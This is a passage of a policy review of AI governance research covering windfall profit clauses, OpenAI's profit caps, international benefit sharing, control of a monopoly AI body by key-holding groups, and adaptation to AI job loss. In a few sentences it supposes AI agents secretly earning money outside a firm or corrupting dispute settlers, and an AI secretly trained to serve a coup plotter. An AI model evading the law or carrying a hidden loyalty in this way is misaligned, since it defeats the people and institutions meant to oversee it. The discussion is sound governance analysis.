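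AI may make evasion easier. *Law-Following AI 3*, an essay on AI agents and such agreements, describes how agents might secretly earn money outside the firm and pass it to the shareholders, or corrupt the people who settle disputes. Agents that reliably obeyed the law would make these promises more credible. But a firm with profits of 1% of gross world product would be one of the most powerful organizations on earth, and O'Keefe and colleagues admit that no contract can guarantee that the rule of law will hold against it.

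### Power and racing

The clause shares the money from AI but leaves the firm in control of the technology, and could even strengthen that control. O'Keefe and colleagues tell firms that people who expect to benefit from their success might press governments not to interfere with them. That pressure is bad for the public, because a country that expects a large payment from an AI company has a reason to regulate it leniently, even if its products are unsafe. A fund independent of the donor would help with corruption but not with this problem, because the payments would still depend on the firm's profits.

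Investors may also prefer firms that have not signed, which would leave the more responsible firms short of capital in a race. O'Keefe and colleagues propose paying the recipients in shares, so that a firm could still raise money by selling new shares with a prior claim on the profits. This makes the promise less burdensome for the firm but also less valuable to the recipients.

A promise to share profits could slow a race to develop advanced AI. Suppose a firm can raise its chance of winning a prize of 100 from 50% to 60% by neglecting safety, at an expected cost to itself of 7 from accidents. The higher chance is worth 10, so the firm gains 3 by neglecting safety. If it had to give away 40% of the prize, the higher chance would be worth only 6, and neglecting safety would no longer pay. But a firm with profits of 2% of world product would give away only about 10%. The higher chance would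 then be worth 9, so the firm would still gain by neglecting safety.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this effect in a formal model of an AI race. Before a clear leader has emerged, there is often a clause that in theory guarantees full safety and raises every firm's expected payoff. This gives firms a reason to sign that doesn't depend on public relations, and again favors signing early. How well the result applies in practice depends on whether all the serious competitors join.

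### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019, when it needed billions of dollars for computing power and set up a "capped-profit" company that outside investors could fund (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

The promise was looser than it sounded. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor, and Fortune (2019) reported that the company would not disclose Microsoft's. OpenAI expected later investors to have lower caps. But *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a post that collects the public evidence, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times within ten years. OpenAI had also written in its original announcement that "we may update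 our implementation as the world changes".

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, remained in control. The foundation held shares worth about $130 billion and would receive more if the company reached a certain valuation. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's 27% stake at around $135 billion. These figures imply that the company was worth $500 billion and that the foundation owned 26% of it.

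Whether the nonprofit gained depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The table compares what the nonprofit would get under each arrangement, assuming the caps would have allowed investors and employees to receive 100 in total. It leaves out the extra shares the foundation may receive and any new shares that shrink its stake.

| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
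|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 13 |
| 100 | 0 | 26 |
| 135 | 35 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 260 |

The foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse in the case of the extreme success that the caps were designed for. OpenAI may have removed the caps at about the time they would have started to matter. Anyone who invested when OpenAI was worth less than $5 billion would have reached 100 times their money at a valuation of $500 billion, if their stake had not been diluted.

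The promise was weak partly because the nonprofit entitled to the excess profits also controlled the company, which wanted more money from investors who disliked the caps. No independent recipient could refuse the change, although the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed it on the public's behalf. A windfall clause with an outside recipient would be harder to undo, but that recipient might still reasonably trade an uncertain claim on enormous profits for $130 billion in shares.

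OpenAI is only one case, but it is the closest thing to a real test of Dafoe's argument. As he expected, its founders found it easier to promise away extreme profits when these were a distant prospect. The promise did not survive in its original form, but the nonprofit's earlier claim is presumably why it received such a large stake. Early promises may be most useful for strengthening the beneficiary's position in later negotiations.

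### Sharing between countries

GovAI returned to the subject in 2025, with less emphasis on windfall profits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, considers three things that countries or firms could share: the resources for building AI (such as computing power), access to AI systems, and the money that AI earns. The reasons for sharing include economic development, poorer countries' wish to control their own technology, and diplomatic aims such as winning support for international rules on AI.

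These options solve different problems. Computing power lets a country build its own systems, but may also spread dangerous capabilities. Access to a finished system costs little to provide, though the supplier can withdraw it in a dispute. Money carries neither risk, but someone has to earn it first, and a government may not spend it on the people who need it.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues including Dafoe, discusses an international partnership that would develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it to countries that would otherwise go without. Access could also be part of a bargain, since countries might accept safety rules more readily if joining brought them something useful. This extends the agenda's question of how to divide future wealth to include what poorer countries could receive now, and under what conditions.

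### Promises and proposals by late 2026

No leading AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. The OpenAI Foundation holds the largest pool of AI wealth with a charitable purpose, and its first announced commitment was $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. Both causes could do a lot of good, but neither provides an income to people who lose their jobs.

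Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. These personal pledges do not bind the company's other shareholders. The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit named after one of the three designs in the GovAI report, is working on ways to share AI's gains more widely, but it has no windfall profits to distribute.

Governments have mostly proposed voluntary funds. Current AI, a partnership that France launched with other governments, foundations and companies in February 2025, began with $400 million for AI projects in the public interest. A year later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries build the skills, data and computing power to use AI. Nvidia would give nearly half that amount each year under the illustrative schedule.

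## Values and institutions for the long run

A promise to share AI profits does not settle what else people want from AI or who should control it. Dafoe discusses both questions under "ideal governance", the arrangements people would build if they could cooperate well enough.

Ideal governance is the least developed part of the agenda and, Dafoe admits, of the field as a whole. For example, his pages on ending arms races refer readers to the ideal governance sections for "the desirable properties of a candidate world hegemon", but those sections don't discuss them. He still thinks the work is useful early, because AI firms and countries already face smaller versions of the same problems.

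### What people want from AI

Dafoe wants to know what publics, cultural groups, researchers, governments and companies each want from AI, and which values they share. Opinion surveys since 2018 have mostly measured what people fear and whom they trust, which answers only part of his question. People's values also change, so he looks for principles that can "learn with us" and prevent large mistakes in the meantime.

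Dafoe takes candidate goals from *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a paper he co-wrote. In it, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume that AI far more capable than humans will arrive this century. They look for ways in which superintelligence should change almost anyone's priorities, without choosing a moral theory. Three of the resulting goals, which they call desiderata, bear directly on wealth and power.

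The first value is universal benefit. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of a catastrophe, so fairness requires that she also share the gains. Unlike the insurance argument for sharing profits, this argument still applies to people who already know that their country won't own the winning firm.

Their second goal, "epsilon-magnanimity", is named after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. In a rich enough world, a tiny amount of generosity could help people a great deal. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year if output were about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, or roughly six doublings. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings would take 210 years at that pace. At 18% a year, the growth rate in one of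 Korinek's scenarios, they would take about 25 years.

In such a world, whether the rich give anything at all matters much more than whether they give 0.1% or 10%. But this goal sets a minimum for everyone without limiting how much one person can own. One person could own almost everything, pay everyone else a comfortable income and later stop paying. Bostrom and colleagues therefore also want power to stay widely spread. They point out that most people would rather have guaranteed control over their own life than a 10% chance of controlling ten lives.

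Continuity, the third goal, limits two kinds of upheaval. If three people own 60, 30 and 10 percent of the wealth, a change to 90, 5 and 5 is concentration. A change to 10, 60 and 30 is what Bostrom and colleagues call permutation, because inequality stays the same but everyone's rank changes. Continuity helps people plan and keep agreements, but limiting permutation can conflict with limiting concentration. If labor's share of income fell, leaving ownership as it is would concentrate income.

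### Security against autonomy

Dafoe sees a tension between two broad principles, security (protection from unsafe AI and the ability to stop a looming catastrophe) and autonomy (freedom, continuity and national sovereignty). He thinks security might require central control of AI development, or close surveillance of AI projects with the ability to shut them down, though cooperation among several powers might be enough.

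The hardest case is an international body with a monopoly on the most capable AI. It is the strongest of four models that Dafoe considers for ending a race:

1. An agency sets safety standards.
2. It also checks compliance and authorizes countries to punish violations.
3. It is strong enough to enforce the rules itself.
4. It controls the dangerous technology itself.

Dafoe considers the first model feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. He names the fourth after the Atomic Development Authority, a body that American officials proposed in 1946 to control nuclear materials worldwide. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on it.

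A body with a monopoly on advanced AI could prevent races because no country would have a comparable system, unless someone built one in secret. The lack of rivals would also make the body's leaders hard to remove, since anyone strong enough to force them out would probably need comparable AI, which would end the monopoly.

Control from within is more promising. For example, five groups of countries could each hold a digital key, and the AI would run only if enough groups approved.

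| Keys needed to run the AI | Groups needed to seize control | Groups needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If there are *n* groups and the AI needs *k* keys, seizing control takes *k* groups and stopping it takes *n* − *k* + 1. The keyholders could remove bad leaders by withholding approval until those leaders left. A higher threshold gives the groups more autonomy but less security. With five groups and five keys, no group could be overruled, but a single group could keep the body from stopping a dangerous project elsewhere. With three keys, the body could act faster, but three groups could impose their will on the other two.

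This arrangement works only if the leaders can't copy the keys or run the AI without them. It also fails if somebody has secretly trained the AI to serve them, as in some scenarios for an AI-enabled coup.

Bostrom and colleagues would limit drastic measures to cases where a failure to cooperate would otherwise end in catastrophe. They call this conditional stabilization, and one form of it is a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. The condition makes a monopoly on power easier to justify, but leaders who hold power only during an emergency have a reason to say that it isn't over. Someone else would have to decide when it ends. Nobody has a convincing way to guarantee that the leaders would then step down, so a monopoly seems worth the risk only if weaker arrangements can't prevent a disastrous race.

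### Capture by a few and tyranny of the many

Dafoe wants institutions that can resist two opposite dangers. In totalitarian capture, a few people take over an institution and use it for their own benefit. In a tyranny of the majority, most members use the institution against the rest, possibly without breaking any rule.

The agenda lists safeguards that countries have used against both capture by leaders and the oppression of minorities by majorities: regular, free and fair elections; protected political expression; the rule of law and independent courts; division of power; constraints on the state; constitutional rights; and federalism. Elections help mainly against capture, because they let people replace their leaders, but they do little for a minority that always loses. Constitutional rights and federalism protect minorities by keeping some matters out of the majority's hands. All of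 these safeguards depend on leaders obeying courts and accepting election results, which would be in doubt if those leaders controlled the world's most capable AI.

AI could also undermine the devices themselves. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a society that gives the vote to digital minds equivalent to people. If such a mind can copy itself 200 times, it and its copies can outvote 100 humans. The society could deny votes to some minds that deserve them, restrict copying, or let political power go to whoever can pay for the most copies. One version of the first option would divide the original's vote among its copies, so that copying brought no advantage. A constitution meant to last for centuries might need rules for this, although the question doesn't have to be settled in 2026.

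Dafoe advises the field to learn from political scientists, and recruit them, instead of reinventing good government.

### One central institution or many?

Two GovAI researchers and a Cambridge colleague used the history of treaties to compare the advantages of a single global body with those of many separate ones (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*).

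A central body can be powerful and consistent. The World Trade Organization, for example, has so much influence that countries writing environmental treaties have avoided trade measures that might conflict with its rules. Separate bodies, by contrast, can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged substitute chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and countries took decades to correct this. Attending many separate forums is also expensive, especially for poorer countries and civil society groups.

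On the other hand, central bodies are slow to create. Nineteen countries needed 8 months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 countries. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target, although when there are many forums, powerful countries can more easily send people to all of them.

Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, since strict rules attract fewer members. For example, negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. An AI monopoly would face an extreme version of this problem, because it would need every leading AI power to join in order to end the race, and those powers would have to give up the most.

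Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend watching whether existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate and fill gaps before deciding whether to centralize. This is sound advice if AI develops slowly, but if it develops quickly, there may not be time for 91 months of negotiation once the gaps are obvious.

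Later researchers mostly asked about particular tasks. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written partly by GovAI staff, uses four tests: whether harm crosses borders, whether firms can escape to countries with laxer rules, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate alone, and whether national systems need to work together.

| Strong case for international governance | Weaker or mixed case |
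|---|---|
| Oversight of companies that supply computing power | Data privacy |
| Tracing the origin of AI-generated content | Tracing the origin of training data |
| Testing of AI models | Distribution of chips |
| Monitoring of incidents | Reduction of bias |
| Procedures for managing risk | |

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes another design, between national regulation and a global regulator, in which an international body would certify whole jurisdictions and each government would remain responsible for the firms on its territory. There have since been many proposals for agreements on AI safety, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews where they agree and differ. Most of these designs are closer to Dafoe's first two models than to his fourth, so they give up some security but avoid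 the problem of leaders whom nobody can remove.

### Cooperative AI

Better institutions can help rivals cooperate, and so can improving the skills and tools that cooperation requires. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed the second approach in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a joint paper from GovAI, DeepMind and the University of Waterloo. They divide cooperation into four capabilities: understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions.

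One example is a self-driving car that may want to cross several lanes. A car in the next lane will make room only if the first one promises not to stay there, so a credible promise would help both. Countries have the same problem in a pandemic, when each may break an agreement to share medical supplies just as the others need them most.

The same capabilities can do harm, since firms can use them to fix prices and a country that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless suggest that large and widely shared improvements in cooperation tend to do more good than harm. Their main reason is that gains in coercion partly cancel out, as when two chess players both train, while gains in cooperation add up. They present this as a hypothesis. It depends on the improvements being widely shared, because if one government had much better tools than everyone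 else, its gains in coercion would not cancel out.

### A vision that rivals could share

Dafoe doesn't expect research on institutions to produce a simple solution soon, so in section 9 of the agenda he looks for a simple picture of what everyone could gain. He argues that if safe AI would bring enormous benefits, it is foolish to fight over who gets more when doing so makes AI less safe.

The prospect of shared abundance won't persuade a government to cooperate on AI if it mainly wants to be first. In a hypothetical example, two countries can race or cooperate. If they race, AI turns out safe 60% of the time, and the winner then gets a payoff of 90 and the loser 10. If they cooperate, it turns out safe 90% of the time and each gets 50. A disaster leaves both with nothing. Even a country that is 80% sure of winning can expect only 44.4 from racing, compared with 45 from cooperating. But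 if it cares only about its lead over its rival, it will prefer to race, because racing gives it an expected lead of 28.8 and cooperating gives it none.

A vision also can't stop anyone from cheating. Dafoe lists conditions that make cooperation on AI more likely, including strong common interests, trust, agreement on what counts as compliance, and ways to check it quickly. A vision helps mainly with common interests. In 2018 he counted the relatively cooperative relationship between China and the West as an advantage, which is harder to do after years of American export controls on chips.

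Companies usually promise clean energy and cures for diseases without saying who would hold power afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI systems would look like. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes aiming for an intermediate state from which people could find their way to an excellent future. A society in viatopia would have wealth, knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war, and would keep its options open while people debated their values, much as a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still get a good education. The proposal is close to Dafoe's idea of principles that learn with us.

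*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025) makes more definite political commitments. It starts from human flourishing, which it ties to stable democracy and economic empowerment, and builds on a philosophy called power-sharing liberalism.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of such proposals, sorts most of them into five groups. They rely on:

- abundance that makes cooperation more rewarding than conflict
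- a right to leave any community
- a waypoint such as viatopia
- a bargain between humanity and its AI successors
- AI that works out what people would want on reflection

Guaranteeing the right to leave a community raises the monopoly problem again, because it requires an authority that is stronger than every community and that nobody can leave.

### Is this work premature?

A common objection to this kind of research is that nobody can plan institutions for a technology whose form is still unknown. The philosopher Karl Popper made a related case for "piecemeal engineering", solving the most urgent problems one at a time. Past utopias are another reason for caution, because many look terrible to later generations and some people have used them to excuse violence.

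Forethought's essay accepts the warning about utopias but argues that piecemeal work gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. A government may, for example, have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to improve safety. Defenders of ideal governance add that a vision can be provisional, leave room for different ways of life, and affect decisions now. For instance, people who want machines to take over only dull jobs should favor AI that works alongside humans, while those who want machines to do all the work need to plan for a basic income.

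MacAskill also argues that the possible gains are large. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival and would then achieve 10% of the future's potential value, for an expected value of 8%. Either guaranteeing survival or increasing the value achieved from 10% to 12.5% would raise the expected value to 10%. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, he considers the strongest objection to be that it is much less clear how anyone could increase the value achieved, which the calculation does not address.

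Researchers could also damage their reputation with officials, who might listen to their advice on testing AI models but may stop if the same researchers talk about the voting rights of digital minds. That is a reason to keep the two kinds of work apart, but it doesn't make the second kind less important.

The objection that this work is premature applies much more strongly to building permanent institutions now than to studying them. Cihon and colleagues' history supports both delaying construction and starting the research, since early choices are hard to undo. But few researchers specialize in ideal governance. *Advanced AI governance*, a broad review of the field, has no separate category for it and places the design of international institutions among general rules of thumb for good policy.

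The most useful criticism in the survey of positive visions is that the visions usually describe an end state and skip the dangerous period before it, when AI is advancing quickly and it is unsettled who will hold power. The survey suggests working first on tools for forecasting, negotiating and checking that agreements are kept, because nearly every vision needs them.

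## Societal adaptation as a narrower question

Research on adaptation focuses on the transition years, which most positive visions of AI leave out. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) examines ways to limit the damage from AI capabilities that have already spread. Three of the five researchers worked at GovAI.

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the "expected negative impacts" of an AI capability that has spread to a given degree. The definition takes as given which capabilities developers create and how those capabilities spread. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its capabilities, and releasing it only to approved customers changes how they spread, so neither counts as adaptation. They call such measures capability-modifying. They compare the distinction to climate policy, where cutting emissions is mitigation and preparing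 for a warmer climate is adaptation.

Bernardi and colleagues expect capability-modifying measures to become less effective as AI gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government can supervise a few large developers, but not everyone who can afford a small model. Restrictions can also block good uses, since removing virology knowledge from a model makes it less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists. Bernardi and colleagues still consider such restrictions crucial, and they worry that readers will take their paper as a reason to neglect them.

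### From capability to harm

They describe the path from an AI system to its effects in five stages:

1. **Development:** somebody builds a capability.
2. **Diffusion:** other people get access to it.
3. **Use:** somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, deliberately or not.
4. **Initial harm:** the use leads to a harmful event.
5. **Impact:** the event has further consequences, such as deaths or lost income.

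Capability-modifying measures act on development and diffusion, and adaptation acts on the other three stages. Avoidance makes a harmful use less common, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the consequences when it does succeed. One of their cases is the manipulation of elections:

| Stage | What happens | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Somebody makes fake videos of politicians or false voting information | Avoidance: criminalize election interference, and require proof that a social media account belongs to a human |
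| Initial harm | Voters believe things they otherwise wouldn't | Defence: run public awareness campaigns, trace where images come from, and label AI-generated content |
| Impact | The result departs from what voters want, and trust in elections falls | Remedy: investigate impartially and, in extreme cases, rerun the election |

Avoidance can work by making an action harder, as the account checks do, or by threatening punishment. As a defence, a campaign that teaches voters to doubt everything could backfire, because a politician can dismiss genuine evidence against him as fake if people believe that nobody can tell real videos from fake ones. One remedy is to rerun the election, which Germany, Malawi and other countries have done after problems unrelated to AI.

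The effects of the three kinds of adaptation multiply. Suppose criminals use AI for 100 attacks a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for an expected harm of $50 million. If avoidance cuts the attacks to 60, defence cuts the success rate to 5%, and remedies cut the cost of each success to $3 million, the expected harm falls to $9 million. If the AI then spreads to five times as many criminals, the expected harm is $45 million with these measures and $250 million without them. By the definition, adaptation has worked equally well in both cases, even though the harm is five times as large after the AI spreads.

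Societies have to keep adapting as AI changes, so Bernardi and colleagues propose a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and compare them.
3. Carry out the best ones and measure whether they work.

They call a society resilient if it is good at repeating this cycle. Early information helps, so they recommend that companies release new systems in stages. Staged release is a capability-modifying measure, but it gives everyone else more time to adapt. Even good information may not lead to action. Countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and the causes of harm from AI are often less direct.

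### Does mass unemployment fit?

The framework is easy to apply to job loss, though Bernardi and colleagues don't work through such a case. The use is a firm giving an employee's work to an AI system, the initial harm is the loss of her job, and the impact is her lost income and its consequences. A tax on replacing staff would be avoidance. Training her for another post at the same firm before her old one disappears would be defence. Unemployment insurance and retraining after she has left would be remedies.

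Avoidance is less attractive for automation than in the election case. Fake videos of politicians have little value, but a firm that automates its office work may offer cheaper services, and a policy that prevents automation gives up those gains. Adapting to automation therefore relies mostly on defence and remedy.

Insurance works well as long as most people have jobs. If a fraction *u* of workers are unemployed and each receives a fraction *r* of the average wage, the people still working have to pay *ru*/(1 − *u*) of their wages. With benefits at half the average wage, they pay 2.6% when 5% are unemployed and about 17% when 25% are. When 75% are unemployed, they would have to pay 150%, which is impossible. The money would then have to come from the owners of capital, which would turn the insurance question into one about ownership.

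Only some ownership measures fit the definition. A public fund that gives everyone a right to capital income, like the basic capital proposal, counts as a remedy because it leaves the development and spread of AI unchanged. Breaking up a dominant AI developer doesn't count because it changes who builds AI, and giving everyone access to the best models doesn't count because it changes how AI spreads.

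Loss of political power fits the chain less well, because the chain requires a harmful event. Citizens could lose bargaining power without one, as employers and governments gradually come to need them less. People who lose their jobs to AI would lose the ability to strike even if they received more in compensation than they used to earn. Bernardi and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote and point out that it would leave people better off, "at least financially".

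Bernardi and colleagues leave these questions aside but don't exclude them. In another of their three cases, companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, and they cite the agenda on the danger of value erosion. One remedy they suggest is for agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies act against companies. They also count more widely shared decision-making power and less market concentration among the benefits of releasing models openly. On employment, they warn that severe disruption could make a society unstable, and that this would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

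### Which workers could adapt?

The most detailed study of adaptation to job loss also comes from GovAI. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimate how well people in different occupations could cope if they lost their jobs. They combine seven data sources, mostly government surveys, to score 356 occupations that cover 95.9% of the American workforce. The score has four components:

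| Component | Measure | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Median wealth without homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt | People with savings can search longer and cut their spending less |
| Transferable skills | Similarity to the skills other occupations need | People whose skills transfer better lose less in earnings |
| Local job market | Density of workers in the areas where people in the occupation work | Displaced workers in sparsely populated parts of Sweden lost more in earnings |
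| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over | Displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 are 16 points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44 |

The skills measure gives more weight to occupations that have many jobs or are likely to grow. Suppose a clerk could move into two occupations with 100,000 jobs each. One has a similarity of 0.9 and will grow by 20%, and the other has a similarity of 0.5 and will shrink by 20%. The clerk's score is (0.9 × 120 + 0.5 × 80) / 200 = 0.74, whereas a plain average would be 0.70.

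Manning and Aguirre then put the four components on a common scale, reverse the one for age, average them with equal weights and rank the occupations. A score of 14% means the average worker in an occupation has more capacity to adapt than 14% of American workers. They compare this score with the occupation's exposure to AI, which they measure using beta from *GPTs are GPTs*.

Exposure and the capacity to adapt tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.502. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, mainly because highly exposed professionals tend to have savings. Another 6.1 million of these workers, or 4.2% of the workforce in the sample, are in the lowest quarter for capacity. That group would be about 9.3 million if exposure and capacity were unrelated. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report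 in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a companion article for the Brookings Institution, that 86% of the 6.1 million are women.

| Occupation | Exposure | Capacity to adapt | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23% | 831,000 |
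| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29% | 53,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97% | 79,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99% | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100% | 385,000 |

The three clerical occupations at the top of the table make up more than four fifths of the vulnerable group. The group's share of local employment is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and governments employ many administrators. But the share varies little, from 3.1% to 5.2% in 90% of the areas studied, so support for particular occupations makes more sense than a program for a few hard-hit regions, which would miss most of these workers.

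The figure of 6.1 million depends on where Manning and Aguirre set the cutoffs. Interpreters and translators fall just outside the group, although they are more exposed than any other occupation in the table. Manning and Aguirre also chose equal weights for simplicity, and occupational averages hide differences between workers, since some secretaries have large savings and some analysts have none. The main pattern holds when they change the components of the index, so it is more reliable than the exact number.

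A more serious limitation is that the index covers people who lose a job, while the clearest decline in the American payroll data is among young people who were never hired. Web developers score 97%, but that score doesn't cover graduates who can't get a first job in web development.

Manning and Aguirre also warn that their index relies on evidence from periods when most of the economy was stable. If many clerks moved into child care at once, they would change the prospects of everybody in that occupation. If transformative AI made whole sets of skills redundant, people with transferable skills might find no jobs that use them. A change in labor's share of income could also mean that historical patterns no longer hold. The index is therefore a good guide to who needs help with moderate displacement, but a poor one to the extreme scenarios that interested Dafoe.

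### Better data on AI and jobs

Governments can't adapt well to changes that they can't see. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed the US Department of Labor to set up a research hub on AI and work. Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* (2025), a paper that GovAI also lists as its own, proposes four tasks for the hub:

- Get anonymized data on AI use from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.
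- Get data on employment, pay and hiring from firms such as ADP and LinkedIn.
- Add questions about AI to government surveys.
- Ask a volunteer committee of economists to analyze the combined data and publish regular forecasts.

The plan is valuable mostly because it links these sources. Usage data can show that people hand bookkeeping over to AI, and payroll data can show that firms hire fewer bookkeepers, but neither alone shows whether the two changes happen in the same places.

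In the spring of 2026, nine senators from both parties also asked the government to collect better data on AI's effects on workers. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported in July that two senators were still pressing for it. In response to the senators' letter, Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) recommends adding three short questions on AI to the monthly survey of about 60,000 households that produces the unemployment rate. It also recommends questions for a new long-term study of young people that starts in 2027, which could help explain what happens to those who struggle to get a first job.

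Its most useful proposal is to add workers' occupations to the wage records that nearly all employers already send to state unemployment insurance agencies. Most states don't require employers to report occupation. If a customer service agent loses her job and becomes an office clerk, the records show her new employer and her new pay, but not her change of occupation. With that information, researchers could check on a large scale whether displaced workers move into lower-paid work, as Dafoe expected. The senators had suggested expanding a survey of employers instead, but only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month.

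Better records would not prove that AI caused a change, because firms often adopt AI while they are expanding or restructuring for other reasons. The proposals cover AI use, jobs and pay, but not who owns the businesses that gain.

In April 2026 the department's chief innovation officer told FedScoop (2026) that the hub would open in "the coming months" and include private data that companies had never shared.

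### GovAI's plans for 2026

In its plans for 2026, GovAI named AI resilience as one of four areas it wanted to expand into, and described it as increasing society's ability to handle negative impacts from AI. The other three were the use of AI by states, the automation of AI research, and AI's effects on innovation and growth. GovAI also wanted its economists to develop ways to track AI's effects on the labor market and to study what makes workers resilient.

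The study by Manning and Aguirre fits the plan for workers, though they must have done most of it in 2025, since the paper is dated 9 January 2026. There is less evidence of work on the broader plan. The recent work that GovAI featured on its website in 2026 includes pieces on a possible intelligence explosion and on autonomous drones, which match two of the other new areas, but nothing labeled as resilience. GovAI's *Research Scholar*, a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, lists six research areas, including the economics of AI but not resilience, although its section on threat modeling mentions using AI to reduce risks. GovAI may be working on resilience under other headings, but it doesn't seem to have become a distinct program.

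Other organizations have taken up the idea. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a Societal Resilience Team that monitors how people and organizations use advanced AI and develops policy proposals. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 treats resilience as critical to managing harm from AI, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026). *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to assess a country's vulnerability and resilience, because testing an AI model alone is a poor guide to the harm it will do in a particular society.

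### The case for adaptation

The best argument for adaptation is that governments can start before anyone knows how far AI will go. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, argues that the case for starting to act doesn't depend on knowing whether AI could hollow out jobs, change them slowly, create new ones or do all three. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from November 2026, also argues that uncertainty is no excuse for not helping workers now. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds a reason for governments that mainly want to win a race. A country's gains from AI depend on how much is left after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so resilience is part of being competitive.

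This argument works better for cheap measures than for expensive ones. Suppose better wage records cost 1 and would save 10 if AI displaced many workers. They are worth having if the chance of displacement is above 10%, so someone who puts it at 20% and someone who puts it at 80% can agree on them. The same two people will disagree about a public fund that costs 30 and would save 60, because it is worth having only if the chance is above 50%. The policies that almost everyone can support are therefore likely to be modest, and support for large changes in ownership will still depend on whose forecast people believe.

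### Who decides how to adapt?

The most important criticism of adaptation is that it takes the distribution of power as given. Nobody seems to have published this criticism of Bernardi and colleagues' framework, but their text supports it. They write that "society" identifies risks and chooses responses, but address most of their recommendations to governments and AI companies, the institutions that could gain power at everyone else's expense. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work might run the whole cycle competently and use it to protect itself.

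Some adaptations could make the problem worse. Requiring proof that a human is behind every social media account would stop fake voters, but depending on how the system is designed, it could also help a government identify its critics. Compensation for lost jobs makes people dependent on whoever pays it, and "Gradual Disempowerment" gives this as one reason to be wary of redistribution by the state.

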